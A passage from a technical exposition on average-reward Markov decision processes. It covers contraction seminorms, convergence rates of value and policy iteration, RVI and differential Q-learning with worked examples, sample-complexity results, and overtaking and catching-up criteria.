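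The distributions reached from two states often don't overlap after one step but do after several. Suppose a machine is good for one week, worn the next and broken from the third, when each week's repair makes it good again with probability 1/2. A good machine is certain to be worn next week and a worn one is certain to be broken, so ω = 0. Over two weeks, any two starting states share at least a quarter of their probability, so the span of the error shrinks by at least a quarter every two sweeps. More generally, if a fixed policy's chain is aperiodic and connects all states, then after some number of steps m every state has a positive probability from every start, and m sweeps strictly shrink the span. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this fact. *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence* (2025) notes that the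 Bellman operator itself also contracts over several steps in unichain, aperiodic processes.

A contraction of this kind also makes the tables in relative value iteration converge in the ordinary sense. *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the argument. The reference entry is always zero, so from one table to the next no entry can change by more than the span of the change, and that span shrinks geometrically.

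This approach fails for some weakly communicating processes. If h and k both solve the optimality equation, then Th = h + g and Tk = k + g, so a sweep leaves h − k unchanged. An operator that contracts in a seminorm must shrink that difference unless its seminorm is already zero. The trader with two towns has solutions (0, 0) and (0, 0.7), which do not differ by a constant. The trader's operator therefore cannot be a contraction, over one step or many, in any seminorm that is zero only for constant vectors. Making the process lazy does not help because it preserves ties in gain.

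### A seminorm fitted to the process

Theorists who analyse learning algorithms prefer a contraction in a single step, since each observed transition is one step. Chen and colleagues construct one by changing how they measure distance. They assume that the agent can reach one particular state z under every deterministic policy, and they make the process lazy, so that at each step it stays in its current state with probability one half.

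Let K be the longest expected time to reach z, or to return to it, under any such policy. A lazy process that arrives at z early can wait there, so from every start it has a positive probability of being at z after exactly K steps. That shared probability shrinks the span over K steps. Chen and colleagues then define

β = (1 − 1/(K·2ᴷ))^(1/(K+1))

and measure a table Q by the largest of the numbers

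span(Q), β⁻¹ × span of Q one step ahead, β⁻² × span of Q two steps ahead, …, β⁻ᴷ × span of Q K steps ahead.

"Span of Q j steps ahead" is the spread, over starting states and actions, of the expected entry of Q after j lazy steps, under whatever policy makes it largest. The policy may change from step to step.

The Bellman operator contracts by the factor β in this seminorm because its outputs for two tables differ by the expected difference between the tables one step ahead, under some possibly random policy. The spread of the new error j steps ahead is therefore at most the spread of the old error j + 1 steps ahead. The latter has a weight larger by a factor of 1/β, so each term before the last is at most β times the old seminorm. For the last term, the old list has no entry at K + 1 steps ahead, but over K + 1 steps the span shrinks to at most β^(K+1) times its original value. Multiplying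 by the last term's weight gives a factor of β⁻ᴷ × β^(K+1) = β.

An example with four towns on a one-way ring shows how the new seminorm differs from the ordinary span. Under the lazy dynamics, a traveller stays or moves to the next town with equal probability. The error starts at 1 in the first two towns and 0 in the others. The first sweep turns (1, 1, 0, 0) into (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5), whose span is still 1, and the second reduces the span to 0.5. The new seminorm falls in the first sweep because it also depends on the spread in later steps. Here K = 4 and β is about 0.9969. Before the first sweep, the spread one step ahead is still 1, so the seminorm is 1/β, or 1.0032. After the sweep it is exactly 1.

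This contraction gives only a weak guarantee of speed. For K = 10, the bound from β is about 78,000 sweeps to halve the error, and each further step in K more than doubles that number. The contraction is useful for proofs about learning from samples. Chen and colleagues leave weakly communicating and multichain processes for future work, and the trader's case shows that any extension would need a seminorm that ignores more than constants.

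### Two results about speed

With a discount, the error of value iteration falls at least as fast as γᵏ. Lee and Ryu conclude that the "correct" rates at γ = 1 are sublinear, proportional to 1/k. But Mustafin and colleagues prove that the rate at γ = 1 is geometric if the optimal policy is unique, unichain and aperiodic. They point out that the process behind Lee and Ryu's lower bound satisfies these assumptions.

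Lee and Ryu measure error as the distance between the one-sweep changes and the gain. They consider every method that builds its next table from the starting table and a combination of past changes, which includes plain and relaxed value iteration. For any k and any number of states from k + 2 up, there is a unichain process with a single action on which the error of these methods after k sweeps is at least 1/(k + 1) times the distance from the starting table to a solution.

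This can happen, for example, when 1,000 states lie in a row, each leading to the next, and the last leads to itself. Only the last state gives a reward, 1 per step, so the gain is 1. Each sweep carries the reward back by one state, so if the table starts at zero, the first state's entry stays at 0 for 999 sweeps. The bracket stays at 0 to 1 during those sweeps, and no way of combining the tables helps, because the first entry is 0 in all of them. The next sweep changes every entry by 1, and the bracket closes.

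Lee and Ryu first fix the number of sweeps and then choose a process with more states than that, whereas Mustafin and colleagues first fix the process and then let the number of sweeps grow. Their bound takes effect only after n² sweeps for a process with n states, which is a million sweeps for the corridor.

Mustafin and colleagues give as a further reason that Lee and Ryu use the sup norm, while their own analysis uses the span. This explains less than it seems to. When the gain is the same from every state, it lies between the smallest and largest one-sweep changes. The sup-norm distance of the changes from the gain is then at most their span, and their span is at most twice that distance. The two measures therefore shrink at the same rate, and the geometric result also holds for Lee and Ryu's measure after enough sweeps.

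The proof of the geometric rate uses the fact that, because the optimal policy is unique, every other action falls short by at least some fixed margin. Value iteration can choose such an action only when the errors in the table outweigh that margin, so each sweep averages the errors with at least some fixed weight on the optimal policy's transitions. Over n² sweeps, these transitions lead from every starting state to the same recurrent states, and the shared part of the error cancels in the span, as in the discounted case.

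The proven rate is geometric but can be extremely slow. For ten states and a smallest transition probability of 0.1, the proof guarantees at best that 100 sweeps reduce the span by about one part in 10⁹⁹. Mustafin and colleagues observed far faster rates in their experiments. Lee and Ryu's bound is the relevant one when a process has many more states than the number of sweeps a programmer can run.

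They also show that the 1/k rate is attainable. Their anchored value iteration mixes each new table with the starting one:

Vₖ = λₖV₀ + (1 − λₖ)TVₖ₋₁, with λₖ = 2/(k + 2).

In every weakly communicating process, periodic or not, the anchored method's error after k sweeps is at most 8/(k + 1) times the initial distance, which is eight times the lower bound. The paper's bound for relaxed value iteration shrinks only like 1/√k. On easy problems, though, relaxed value iteration can converge faster. On the swapping chain it is exact after one sweep, while the anchored method's error after an odd number k of sweeps is 1/(2(k + 2)), which is still about 0.005 after 99 sweeps.

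### Policy iteration for unichain problems

Howard's policy iteration avoids periodicity altogether, because it solves equations instead of following the process forward. For a policy π with one recurrent class, each round has two steps:

1. Evaluation: solve g + h(s) = r(s, π(s)) + Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) h(s′) for all states, with h set to 0 in one reference state.
2. Improvement: in each state choose an action that maximizes r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′), keeping the current action if it ties.

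The algorithm stops when no action changes, because g and h then solve the optimality equation. With n states, the evaluation step solves n equations for g and the n − 1 remaining biases.

Suppose the owner always runs the machine. It ends up worn, so the gain g is 0.5. With h(worn) = 0, the equation for the good state is 0.5 + h(good) = 1 + 0.8h(good), so h(good) = 2.5. In the worn state, the reward plus the expected h of the next state is 0.5 for running and 2.5 for repairing, so the new policy repairs. Its gain is 5/6, with h(good) = 5/6, and the next improvement step changes no actions.

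The gain never falls from one round to the next. It rises by the average improvement in the scores, weighted by how often the new policy visits each state. Here the only improvement is 2, in the worn state, where the new policy spends one week in six, so the gain rises by 2/6, from 1/2 to 5/6. If all improvements are in states that the new policy eventually leaves for good, the gain stays the same and the bias rises instead. The algorithm never returns to an earlier policy, so it stops after finitely many rounds.

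### Gain first, then bias

Suppose the owner starts with the policy that repairs a good machine and runs a worn one. Its gain is 0 from the good state and 0.5 from the worn one, so the evaluation equation, which allows only one g, has no solution. Policy iteration for multichain problems therefore computes a gain for every state, from the equations

g(s) = Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) g(s′)

g(s) + h(s) = r(s, π(s)) + Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) h(s′),

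with h set to 0 in one state of each recurrent class. The improvement then has two stages:

1. In each state, look for an action with a larger expected gain Σ p(s′ | s, a) g(s′) than the current one. If there is such an action in any state, switch to the best one there and evaluate again.
2. If no action raises the expected gain, compare r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′), but only among actions that tie for the largest expected gain.

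In the good state, repairing has an expected gain of 0 and running has 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the owner switches to running. In the worn state, running has 0.5 and repairing has 0, so the owner keeps running. The new policy is to always run, and one more round produces the optimal policy.

The order of the stages matters at the fork. An agent that takes the immediate reward of 5 has a gain of 0, while the other road has an expected gain of 1, so the first stage switches roads. Comparing biases alone would keep choosing the reward of 5 in every round.

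Value iteration on the same fork has no separate stage for the gain, so it takes the reward of 5 until the total from the better state overtakes it, after six sweeps. If the better state gave a reward of only 0.01 a step, this would take more than 500 sweeps. In *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs*, Zurek and Chen (2025) use the term navigation subproblem for the task of steering towards the connected part of the process with the highest gain, and design variants of value iteration that solve it faster. Lee and Ryu's guarantees for multichain processes also begin only after a number of sweeps inversely proportional to the smallest loss of gain from a wrong action.

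Policy iteration needs few rounds in these examples, but each round requires solving a system of linear equations, and Schweitzer and Federgruen regarded value iteration as the only practical method for problems with very many states. There is also no good general bound on the number of rounds. *Exponential Lower Bounds For Policy Iteration* (2010) shows that when every policy the algorithm considers has a gain of zero, the bias decides every switch, so the algorithm makes the same choices as policy iteration for undiscounted total reward. Examples that take exponentially many rounds for total reward therefore also take exponentially many for average reward.

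## Learning average-reward values from experience

Q-learning doesn't need the transition probabilities, but with γ = 1 its table entries grow without limit on a task that never ends. Relative value iteration prevents this by subtracting a reference entry from every entry in the table after each sweep. Q-learning changes one entry at a time, so the subtraction has to be part of each update.

### RVI Q-learning

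Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar (2001), in *Learning Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes with Average Cost*, gave the first rigorous convergence analysis of Q-learning for the long-run average. Their main algorithm, RVI Q-learning, takes its name from relative value iteration. After taking action a in state s, receiving r and arriving in s′, the agent makes the change

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r − f(Q) + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

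The normalizing function f reduces the table to one number, which estimates the gain. This number can be a single fixed entry, the average of all entries, or the largest entry. The 2001 paper requires that adding a constant c to every entry raises f(Q) by c, that multiplying every entry by a positive number multiplies f(Q) by the same number, and that f(Q) changes at most in proportion to the change in the table.

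The rule about constants creates feedback. In a process with one state, one action and a reward of 1, let f(Q) = Q. The update is then Q ← Q + α(1 − Q), which pulls the entry towards the gain of 1. Without f it would be Q ← Q + α, and the entry would rise forever. The feedback also removes old sampling errors. If the reward is instead +1 for heads and −1 for tails of a fair coin, the effect of an early run of heads never fades in Q-learning at γ = 1. With f(Q) = Q and step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, it does fade, because the entry is the plain average of the tosses so far.

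On the machine, let f(Q) be the entry for repairing a worn machine, and start with a table of zeros and a fixed step size of 0.5. The owner runs a good machine for two weeks and earns 1 each time. It is still good after the first week and worn after the second. The updates are

- Q(good, run) = 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0 + 0 − 0) = 0.5
- Q(good, run) = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0 + 0 − 0.5) = 0.75.

In the third week the owner repairs the machine, which gives no reward and leads to the good state, now worth 0.75. The reference entry rises to 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, and this becomes the estimate of the gain. In the fourth week the machine runs and stays good, and the owner subtracts 0.375 from the reward:

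Q(good, run) = 0.75 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.375 + 0.75 − 0.75) = 1.0625.

The gain estimate changes only in weeks when the owner repairs a worn machine, because f looks at that entry alone.

### Differential Q-learning

Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, do without a reference entry. Their differential Q-learning keeps a separate number R̄ for the gain and updates it with the same error that updates the table. This temporal-difference error is the gap between the new evidence and the old entry:

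δ = r − R̄ + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

The agent then sets Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ and R̄ ← R̄ + ηαδ, where η is a positive constant.

Differential Q-learning updates R̄ with the temporal-difference error δ, so it can find the best gain while the agent follows a different policy. Once the table and R̄ solve the optimality equation, δ averages zero for every state and action, however often the agent chooses each one. Moving R̄ towards the observed rewards with the error r − R̄ would instead measure the gain of the policy the agent follows. For an owner who learns by choosing between running and repairing at random, that gain is about 0.46 a week, while the best gain is 0.83.

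The table shows both algorithms run on the same four weeks, with α = 0.5, η = 0.5 and all values starting at zero. The last row gives the values each would converge to with shrinking step sizes.

| After week | RVI: run good | RVI: repair worn | RVI: gain | Differential: run good | Differential: repair worn | Differential: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.250 |
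| 2 | 0.750 | 0 | 0 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.156 | 0.391 |
| 4 | 1.063 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.930 | 0.156 | 0.543 |
| Limit | 1.667 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 1.125 | 0.292 | 0.833 |

In differential Q-learning the gain estimate R̄ changes every week. In week 2, for example, δ = 1 − 0.25 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.25, which raises the entry by 0.125 and R̄ by 0.0625. The values that the two algorithms converge to differ by 0.542 in every entry, so they give the same policy.

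Differential Q-learning is a case of RVI Q-learning. Each update changes R̄ by η times the change in the table, so R̄ always equals its starting value plus η times the total change in all the entries. After week 4, R̄ is 0.5 × (0.930 + 0.156) = 0.543. Wan and colleagues use this to cover both algorithms in one proof, with f(Q) equal to a constant plus η times the sum of the entries. Adding c to every entry raises f(Q) by c times η times the number of entries, so the rule about constants must allow f(Q) to rise by any positive multiple of c.

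### From noisy updates to a differential equation

The convergence proofs replace the random updates with a smooth motion that is easier to follow. Let B be the undiscounted Bellman operator for tables of Q-values, with output r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′). On average, an update moves the entry for (s, a) by α times

(BQ)(s, a) − f(Q) − Q(s, a).

The rest of the movement is sampling noise with mean zero. When the step sizes are small, the table hardly changes over many updates, so the noise nearly cancels. If all entries get comparable numbers of updates, the table then follows the differential equation

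dQ/dt = BQ − f(Q) − Q,

where the clock t advances by the step size at each update. The usual conditions on step sizes ensure that the clock never stops and that the noise still to come eventually becomes negligible.

A table Q is a rest point when Q = BQ − f(Q). This is the average-reward optimality equation with f(Q) in place of the gain, and it can hold only if f(Q) equals the best gain g. The rest points are therefore exactly the solutions of the optimality equation for which f(Q) = g.

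The next step shows that every path leads to a rest point. Abounadi and colleagues compare the equation with a second one, dY/dt = BY − g − Y, which uses the true gain. The agent could not run it, since g is unknown, but it is simpler to analyse. The operator B is nonexpansive in the sup norm, and a theorem of Borkar and Soumyanath shows that Y never moves further from any solution of the optimality equation and converges to one of them. If Q and Y start from the same table, they differ at every later time by a single number z, the same for all entries, because f(Q) and g only shift the table up or down. This number follows

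dz/dt = g − f(Y + z).

If z is too high, f(Q) exceeds g and z falls, and if z is too low, it rises. So z also converges, and Q = Y + z converges to a solution with f(Q) = g.

This argument places weaker conditions on f than the 2001 ones. Yu, Wan and Sutton (2025), in *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration*, require f to strictly increase as the constant added to every entry increases, and to be unbounded in both directions, with a similar condition for very large tables. An owner who knows that the gain lies between 0.5 and 1 can use an f that exaggerates estimates outside this range, so that the updates correct them more strongly.

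### Why the entries stay bounded

The comparison with a differential equation assumes that the entries stay bounded, which requires a separate proof. With a discount, the contraction keeps them within fixed bounds. Here the map Q → BQ − f(Q) can increase the distance between two tables. Suppose that, of two tables for the machine, the second is higher by 1 in the reference entry and lower by 1 everywhere else. In the second table, the good state is worth 1 less and f(Q) is 1 higher, so the output for repairing a worn machine is lower by 2, and the sup-norm distance between the tables doubles.

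The proofs use a criterion of Borkar and Meyn that concerns tables with very large entries. If the entries are in the millions, rewards of about 1 make almost no difference. Dividing the table by the size of its entries and letting that size grow gives the same differential equation with all rewards set to zero. The criterion requires every table to converge to zero under this equation.

Weakly communicating processes meet this criterion. With zero rewards, the only solutions of their optimality equation are tables with the same number in every entry, and f then drives that number to zero. The criterion can fail when there are two absorbing states. If one has the value 1 and the other −1, and f is the average of the entries, then f(Q) = 0 and the table does not change.

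The criterion alone is not enough for a proof when the agent updates one entry at a time. Yu, Wan and Sutton report that the 2001 proof relied on an unproved assertion at this point. They also report that the argument in Wan, Naik and Sutton was incorrect, correcting Wan and Sutton's own earlier work. They supply the missing proof in a companion paper.

The order of updates also matters more than with a discount. Discounted Q-learning converges if every entry receives infinitely many updates. The average-reward proofs require each entry to receive at least some fixed fraction of all updates in the long run, and the updates to be evenly spread. Each entry's step size must also depend on how many updates that entry has had. Wan and colleagues show that step sizes such as 1/n meet these conditions if the agent eventually settles into a fixed policy under which every entry keeps receiving a positive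 share of the updates.

### What the proofs cover

The 2001 theorem assumes that the process is unichain and that one particular state is recurrent under every policy. Under these assumptions, RVI Q-learning converges with probability one to the only solution with f(Q) = g. The theorem does not cover the machine with all its options, which is not unichain. The 2001 paper's other algorithm, SSP Q-learning, actually uses a special state. It treats each return to that state as the end of a stochastic shortest path problem and subtracts the gain from the reward at every step. Under the best policy, these reduced rewards add up to zero on average between returns. For the machine, a repair loses 5/6, and an average of five good weeks follow, each adding 1/6.

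Wan and colleagues call RVI Q-learning's assumption of a common recurrent state unnecessarily restrictive, because the argument requires only that the solution be unique up to a constant. Wan, Naik and Sutton had already assumed only this uniqueness, for weakly communicating processes. This assumption covers the machine but excludes the trader with two equally good towns, because the two biases there can differ by any amount up to 1.

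Wan and colleagues remove the uniqueness condition. They prove that for every weakly communicating process, with probability one, the gain estimate converges to g, the table converges to a connected set of solutions with f(Q) = g, and every greedy policy is optimal from some time on. For example, in the trader's problem, let f(Q) be the entry for leaving town 1. At a solution this entry equals the gain, 1, so the value of town 2 must be 2, but the value of town 1 can be anything from 1 to 3.

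They tested both algorithms on this process, with ten runs of 20,000 steps for each. The agent stayed where it was with probability 0.8 and moved with probability 0.2. The final tables all lay in the predicted region, but at different points. The same happened when they added a state that the agent never returns to after leaving.

Such a state can break RVI Q-learning if f depends only on its entries. Suppose the machine arrives in a crate and f(Q) is the entry for unpacking it. The owner never updates this entry after the first week, so f(Q) stays fixed and no longer corrects the other entries. Wan and colleagues therefore require f to still depend on the entries for states that keep recurring. Differential Q-learning meets this requirement because its f adds up all the entries.

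A table that converges to a set of solutions might never settle on one of them. Yu and colleagues point out that it could stay near one solution, then another, for longer and longer periods, which would look like convergence on a plot. They prove that the table converges to a single solution, which depends on the random experience, if the step sizes are small enough and each state-action pair's share of the updates settles quickly enough. For ordinary decision processes with f equal to a single entry, step sizes of 1/(An) qualify if A is above 6.

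Such step sizes make learning slow. In the one-state process, each update multiplies the error by 1 − α. Step sizes of 1/(7n) need more than a million updates to reduce the starting error tenfold, while step sizes of 1/n remove it at the first update. The greedy policy becomes optimal in either case, so an agent that only has to act well gains little from the stronger guarantee.

The 2025 results also cover semi-Markov processes, in which steps can take different lengths of time. Yu and colleagues mention that Yu and Heidt have since combined these results with a decomposition of the process to obtain learning algorithms for multichain problems.

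### How much experience is enough

None of these theorems gives a rate of convergence. Researchers have proved rates mostly for the synchronous version, in which each round samples one transition for every state-action pair. Some results bound the error of the table, measured in the span seminorm. Others bound the Bellman residual, the span of BQ − Q, which is at least as large as the greedy policy's shortfall in gain.

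Chen and colleagues compare their result with earlier ones by Zhang and colleagues (2021), Jin and colleagues (2024), and Bravo and Cominetti (2024). The table also includes the result of Kar and colleagues. The last column shows how the required experience grows as the target ε shrinks, ignoring logarithmic factors and any that depend on the process.

| Result | Assumption | Quantity brought down to ε | Growth |
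|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The Bellman operator contracts over several steps | Error of the table | ε⁻² |
| Jin and colleagues | Unichain | Error of the table | ε⁻⁹ |
| Bravo and Cominetti | Unichain | Expected Bellman residual | ε⁻⁶, or worse than ε⁻¹⁰ |
| Chen and colleagues | One state is reachable from everywhere under every policy | Error of the table and loss of the greedy policy | ε⁻² |
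| Kar and colleagues | Weakly communicating | Expected loss of the greedy policy | ε⁻¹ |

Zhang and colleagues assume a contraction. Chen and colleagues consider that assumption hard to verify, and derive their contraction from the lazy version of the process. They also prove the ε⁻² rate for an agent that learns from a single stream of experience. Jin and colleagues approximate the average reward with a changing discount factor.

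The two figures for Bravo and Cominetti, who study noisy iterations of any nonexpansive map, come from different accounts of their work. Chen and colleagues list ε⁻⁶, which, according to Kar and colleagues, holds when the noise has bounded variance. In RVI Q-learning the noise depends on the table, since the value of a sampled next state varies more when the entries are further apart. Kar and colleagues say that the residual then shrinks slightly more slowly than n^(−1/10) over n rounds, so the number of rounds needed to reach a residual of ε grows slightly faster than ε⁻¹⁰.

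Kar and colleagues prove that the mean squared residual falls like 1/n, so bringing a typical residual down to ε takes a number of rounds proportional to ε⁻², as in the better results above. The ε⁻¹ in the last row therefore does not mean that their method needs less experience than Chen and colleagues' method for the same accuracy.

The improvement to ε⁻¹ is possible because a finite process has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest nonzero loss, which Kar and colleagues call the policy gap Δ. The next-best policy for the machine is to run it all the time, which earns 1/2 instead of 5/6, so Δ = 1/3. The greedy policy's loss is either zero or at least Δ, so it is never more than its square divided by Δ. The mean squared loss falls like 1/n, so the expected loss does too. When ε is far below Δ, requiring an expected loss of at most ε mainly limits how often learning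 ends with a wrong policy.

### Linear regularity

Kar and colleagues obtain their rate without any contraction. They use a property called linear regularity: there is a constant κ such that, for every table Q,

distance from Q to the nearest fixed point ≤ κ × the change that the map makes to Q.

A discounted Bellman operator has this property with κ = 1/(1 − γ). The stopping rule for value iteration uses this inequality. A map can also have the property without being a contraction. For example, the map that sends a number x to −x preserves all distances, but it moves x by 2|x|, and x is |x| away from the fixed point 0, so the property holds with κ = 1/2. Moving halfway from x to −x reaches 0 in one step.

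Being nonexpansive is not enough, as an example from Kar and colleagues shows. Their map subtracts 1 from every number above 1, sends the numbers between 0 and 1 to 0, and leaves negative numbers unchanged. It moves every x above 1 by exactly 1, however far x is from the fixed points, so no constant κ works.

The trader's operator, with the gain subtracted, is linearly regular, although it cannot contract in any seminorm that ignores only constants. If the towns have values 3 and 0, a sweep gives 3 and 2, a change of 2, and the nearest solution is (2, 1), at a distance of 1. In general, if the values differ by d > 1, a sweep changes the table by d − 1, and the nearest solution is (d − 1)/2 away. Kar and colleagues prove that the operator for Q-values is linearly regular in every finite weakly communicating process.

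The proof of the rate replaces f(Q) by the true gain. In the synchronous version every entry has the same step size, so this shifts the whole table by a constant and leaves the residual and the greedy policy unchanged. The choice of f therefore doesn't affect which policy the synchronous algorithm finds. The proof then divides the rounds into blocks, each with a total step size of about 128κ². Without noise, a known result for nonexpansive maps implies that the residual at the end of a block is small compared with the distance to the solution set at its start. By linear regularity, the distance at the end is then at most a quarter of the distance at the start. Sampling adds an error whose mean square is proportional to the step size at the start of the block, and later blocks shrink this error. The noise can be bounded because the spread of the table's entries is at most a constant times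 the sum of one and the residual.

The constants are very large. Kar and colleagues show that κ can be taken as the larger of 1 + 𝒯 and (1 + 3D)(1 + 1/Δ). For a communicating process, D is the longest expected time between any two states by the quickest route, and 𝒯 is the longest expected time an optimal policy takes to reach a set of states that it is certain to reach. For the machine, D and 𝒯 are both 5, the average life of a good machine, so κ = 16 × 4 = 64. With the theorem's step sizes, the first step is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹, and the expected loss is guaranteed to be below 0.01 only after about 4 × 10²⁶ rounds. Value iteration with known probabilities finds the best policy for this machine after two sweeps.

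These constants do not affect the exponent of ε for a fixed process, but they matter when comparing processes. The bound grows like κ⁶/(Δε), and κ contains 1/Δ, so the bound is proportional to Δ⁻⁷ε⁻¹. If the gap Δ is as small as the target ε, this becomes ε⁻⁸. For a learner that can sample any transition at will, the best possible guarantee over all weakly communicating processes is proportional to ε⁻², and Kar and colleagues say they do not improve on it. They show that RVI Q-learning itself eventually reaches the 1/n rate in each such process. Kar and colleagues disclose that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra suggested the linear regularity condition and drafted preliminary proofs, and that they checked all results themselves. They leave open the rate for an agent that updates one entry at a time and whether the constants can be smaller.

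### Beyond tables

All these guarantees are for a program that stores a table with one number for each state-action pair. Wan and colleagues warn that RVI Q-learning may no longer converge if a formula replaces the table.

This can happen even when the exact iteration converges quickly. Suppose a process has two states and one action, gives no rewards, and stays in its current state with probability 0.95. The gain is 0, and a table is correct whenever its two entries are equal. Relative value iteration shrinks the difference between the entries by a factor of 0.9 in each sweep. Now suppose the program can store only pairs of the form (−x, 2x). A sweep turns (−x, 2x) into (−0.85x, 1.85x), and subtracting the first entry from both gives (0, 2.7x). The closest storable pair by least squares is (−1.08x, 2.16x). The stored values therefore grow by 8 per cent in every round, although the program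 could store the correct table (0, 0).

Fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly fits a function to the output of the Bellman operator on a batch of samples, has the same weakness with or without a discount. Without a discount, how fast errors shrink depends entirely on how quickly the process forgets its starting state, so the method tolerates only small fitting errors when the process mixes slowly.

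According to Wan and colleagues, the average-reward methods practitioners use most, particularly in robotics, are actor-critic methods. These directly adjust a parametrized policy in the direction that raises its gain, and use estimated values only to find that direction. Formulas are easier to use in them than in RVI Q-learning, but their theory needs stronger conditions on the process, such as that every policy keeps visiting all the states. One reason is that the gain must change smoothly with the policy. The trader's gain does not, because when the trader has a fixed probability of leaving each town, however small, the long-run share of days in a town depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. If town 2 paid only 0.9 a day, two policies that almost always stay in the current town could have gains of nearly 1 and nearly 0.9.

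## Comparing endless reward streams: total reward, overtaking and catching-up

The long-run average does not depend on the rewards in any finite number of steps. An owner who wastes a million units of reward in the first week, and from then on runs a good machine and repairs a worn one, has a gain of 5/6, the same as an owner who wastes nothing. After that week, their running totals always differ by a million. Theorists can account for this difference by keeping the infinite sum in problems where it is always well defined, or by comparing two reward streams date by date.

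### Rewards of one sign

If no reward is negative, the running total never falls, so it either approaches a finite limit or grows to infinity. Likewise, if no reward is positive, the total either approaches a finite limit or falls to minus infinity. Ralph Strauch worked out the theory for nonpositive rewards, called negative dynamic programming, in 1966. David Blackwell did the same for nonnegative rewards, called positive dynamic programming, in 1967.

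When rewards are nonnegative, the best total reward is easy to find with value iteration started from zeros. After n sweeps, the table Vₙ gives the most that any policy can collect in n steps, so no policy's total exceeds the limit of these tables. The best total is also at least this limit, because later rewards cannot reduce what an agent has already collected.

Finding a policy that attains the best total is harder. In the one-state maze, where leaving pays 1 and staying pays 0, the optimal value is 1. With that value in the table, leaving scores 1 + 0 and staying scores 0 + 1. The two actions tie, so a policy that always stays is greedy for the optimal values, but it earns nothing. This problem is separate from the maze's Bellman equation having many solutions, because it occurs even when the table holds the correct value.

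To see what goes wrong, follow a policy that is greedy for V* for n steps from state s. The Bellman equation holds with equality at each step, so

V*(s) = E[rewards in the first n steps] + E[V*(sₙ)],

where sₙ is the state after n steps. If the last term goes to zero, the policy collects V*(s). In the example, the agent is always in a state worth 1, so the last term stays at 1 and the rewards stay at 0. With nonpositive rewards the last term is never positive. The rewards in the first n steps therefore add up to at least V*(s), and every greedy policy is optimal.

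A policy whose own values solve the Bellman equation is optimal if those values are nonnegative, because no other policy can collect more than those values over any number of steps. This test can fail when rewards are nonpositive. For example, a state may have a loop with reward 0 and an exit with reward −5. The values of the policy that leaves solve the equation, but staying in the loop gives a higher total reward.

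Infinitely many states or actions bring further difficulties. Suppose a gambler in state n can stop and collect 2ⁿ − 1, or toss a fair coin that leads to state n + 1 on heads and to ruin on tails. A plan to stop after k more heads is worth 2⁻ᵏ(2ⁿ⁺ᵏ − 1) = 2ⁿ − 2⁻ᵏ. The gambler can never attain the best total, 2ⁿ, but from any given start can come as close to it as desired with a fixed stopping state. No single rule comes that close from every start, because a rule that stops in state m loses 1 when the gambler starts there. *A Note on Positive Dynamic Programming* uses the term "pointwise good" for the strategies that always exist in countable positive problems. If some policy attains the best total in such a problem, then a policy that keeps to one rule attains it too. This result is Blackwell's, and Orkin (1974) extends it to larger state spaces in *On Stationary Policies*.

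When rewards are nonpositive, value iteration from zeros can converge to the wrong values. Suppose a debtor must eventually pay 1 but may first choose any number of weeks to wait. The best total over n weeks is 0 for every n, because the debtor can choose a longer wait. The initial state's value therefore stays at 0 in every sweep, although the debtor eventually pays 1 whatever the choice. In the limit, every state in which the debtor is already waiting has the correct value, −1, so one more sweep gives −1 for the initial state too. Maitra and Sudderth (1990), in *The Optimal Reward Operator in Negative Dynamic Programming*, prove that continuing past the limit in this way, as often as necessary, finds the optimal values in Strauch's model.

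None of this helps the owner of the machine, whose total is infinite with or without repairs.

### Overtaking and catching-up

Let u and v be two streams of expected rewards, and let D_N be the total of u minus the total of v over the first N steps.

Under the overtaking criterion, u is at least as good as v if there is a date after which D_N is never negative. Under the catching-up criterion, u is at least as good as v if

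lim inf D_N ≥ 0 as N grows,

which means that for every ε > 0, however small, u is eventually never behind by more than ε. Under either criterion, u is strictly better if it is at least as good as v and v is not at least as good as u.

The two criteria rank the streams v = (1, 0, 0, 0, …) and u = (0, 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, …) differently, where the Nth entry of u is 1/(N(N − 1)) for N ≥ 2. After N steps, v totals 1 and u totals 1 − 1/N, so D_N = −1/N. Since u is always behind, v is strictly better under overtaking, but the streams tie under catching-up because the gap shrinks to zero. The criteria also differ when an owner can either sell a good machine for 5 or run it until it wears out and then scrap it. Running it earns 5(1 − 0.8ᴺ) on average over N weeks, which approaches 5 but never reaches it. Selling is therefore strictly better under overtaking but ties with running the machine under catching-up.

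Authors use these names differently. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2017) uses "overtaking" for the lim inf condition above, which is called catching-up here. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame, 2007) uses it for a strict ranking that requires lim inf D_N > 0 for u to beat v. The choice of definition can change the ranking. For (1, 0, 1, 0, …) against (0, 1, 0, 1, …), D_N alternates between 1 and 0, so the first stream is strictly better under both criteria as defined here, but Zame's version does not rank the pair.

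If one policy has a higher gain than another, its lead in total reward grows without limit, so it is better under both criteria. When the gains are equal, a difference in early rewards, such as the million units that the first owner threw away, can still make one policy better.

### From Ramsey to decision processes

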